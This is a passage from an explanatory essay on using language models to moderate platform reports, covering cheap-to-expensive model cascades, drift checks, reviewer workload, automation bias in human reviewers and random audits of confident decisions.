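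It is harder to guarantee that a system catches most violations than that it agrees with a more expensive model. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) studies systems in which a cheap model handles the easy cases and an expensive one handles the rest. It proves that when positive cases are rare, no method can guarantee finding most of them and still be selective. A platform that wanted a guarantee of catching 90% of a rare violation would therefore have to flag many harmless posts. The paper's guarantees also concern agreement with the expensive model, which can be wrong. In some of its tests, an earlier method that claimed to miss its target at most 10% of the time missed it more than 75% of the time.

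Platforms can watch for some of these changes with a simple check. Saeed and colleagues compared the model's last 50 answers with its usual mix of answers. This caught 95–99% of changes in how common each correct answer was, which tests based on confidence had missed. If a model that normally finds violations in 30% of reports suddenly finds them in 5%, a false-report campaign is one possible explanation, but someone would have to read some of the reports to find out.

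### What happens after escalation

Most of this research does not study what happens after a model escalates a case. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) says that how people should review the undecided cases "remains open". The escalation rule assumed a reviewer who is available and always right, but real reviewers are sometimes unavailable and make mistakes.

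#### Too few reviewers

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 reports a day and escalates 15% of them. At three minutes each, the escalated reports would take 750 hours to review, or about 125 people working six hours a day. Reviewing the least confident half of all decisions, as in Hu's tests, would take more than 400 people.

Meta's employees say the company has too few reviewers after staff cuts. A platform in that position can raise *C_h* until its reviewers can handle the number of escalated cases. Doubling *C_h* from 1 to 2 in the first example narrows the range for escalation from 0.2–0.9 to 0.4–0.8. Reviewers then see the cases where their review helps most, and the platform accepts more automatic mistakes on the others. This is better than letting the queue grow, because a post has to be either visible or hidden while it waits, and a threat that stays up for two days may do its harm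 before a reviewer reads it.

#### Harder cases

Automation also changes which reports reviewers see. Suppose 80 of every 100 reports are easy and 20 are hard, and reviewers are right on 98% of the easy ones and 75% of the hard ones. Overall, they are right 93% of the time. If the model takes over all the easy reports, reviewers' accuracy falls to 75%, although they are no worse at the job. *Power Echoes* (2026) also cites research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment.

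If a reviewer is wrong a quarter of the time, each review carries, on average, an added cost equal to a quarter of the cost of a mistake. In the first example, this narrows the range worth escalating from 0.2–0.9 to about 0.56–0.74. A platform that ignored reviewers' mistakes would send reviewers many cases that it could handle at lower cost without them.

*Venire* (2024) describes a system for community moderators that predicts which cases they will disagree about and sends those to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently. If three reviewers are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. In this example, the improvement doesn't justify the cost of two more reviewers for an ordinary post, but it would if the stakes were ten times higher, as they may be for an account ban.

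#### Deferring to the model

Reviewers may also go along with the model's suggestion. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises decades of research on automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military, and adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more believable. *Power Echoes* cites research that found the same tendency in human moderators.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason. Another saw AI arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. A third group had no AI help.

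| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

By these figures, showing people a single suggestion works better than showing them the arguments only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The model is most likely to be wrong on escalated cases, even if it is that accurate across all reports. In Bachar and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini on text, about two-thirds of the escalated decisions were wrong. At that rate, people who saw one suggestion would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 77% for those who saw the arguments.

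The participants were members of the public filing reports, so professional moderators might defer to the AI less, or more if they are working to a quota. Showing arguments also did not appear to reduce severe penalties, such as removal, when the AI suggested a law that was too broad. In those cases, 92% of people who saw arguments chose a severe penalty, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

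Kath and colleagues recommend that models give human experts reasons in hard cases, and also describe a system that points reviewers to the relevant parts of the policy. Pointing to the policy is probably safer, because it saves reviewers reading time without suggesting a decision.

#### Random audits

None of these methods escalates a confident mistake that shows no warning signs. To find such mistakes, people have to check a random sample of the decisions that the system did not escalate. Suppose a model makes 100,000 confident decisions and 2% are wrong. An audit of 1,000 would find about 20 mistakes, enough to estimate that the error rate is between roughly 1.2% and 3.1%.

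The same audit provides very little information about small groups. If 1% of the reports are in Amharic, only about ten of the audited cases will be, and finding no mistakes among ten is still compatible with an error rate of 26%. The platform should therefore check extra cases in languages and policies where it has few reports or suspects a problem. It should also check rejected reports, because the people who filed them rarely appeal.

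Auditors shouldn't know what the model decided. If the platform mixes the audited cases into the ordinary queue, auditors also can't tell whether a case is there because the model was unsure. Auditing a random sample also helps with training. An error predictor trained only on escalated cases has no examples of confident mistakes, so it can't learn to recognise them, while a random sample includes some. The same sample can show whether the model's probabilities are still calibrated and whether a guarantee still holds.
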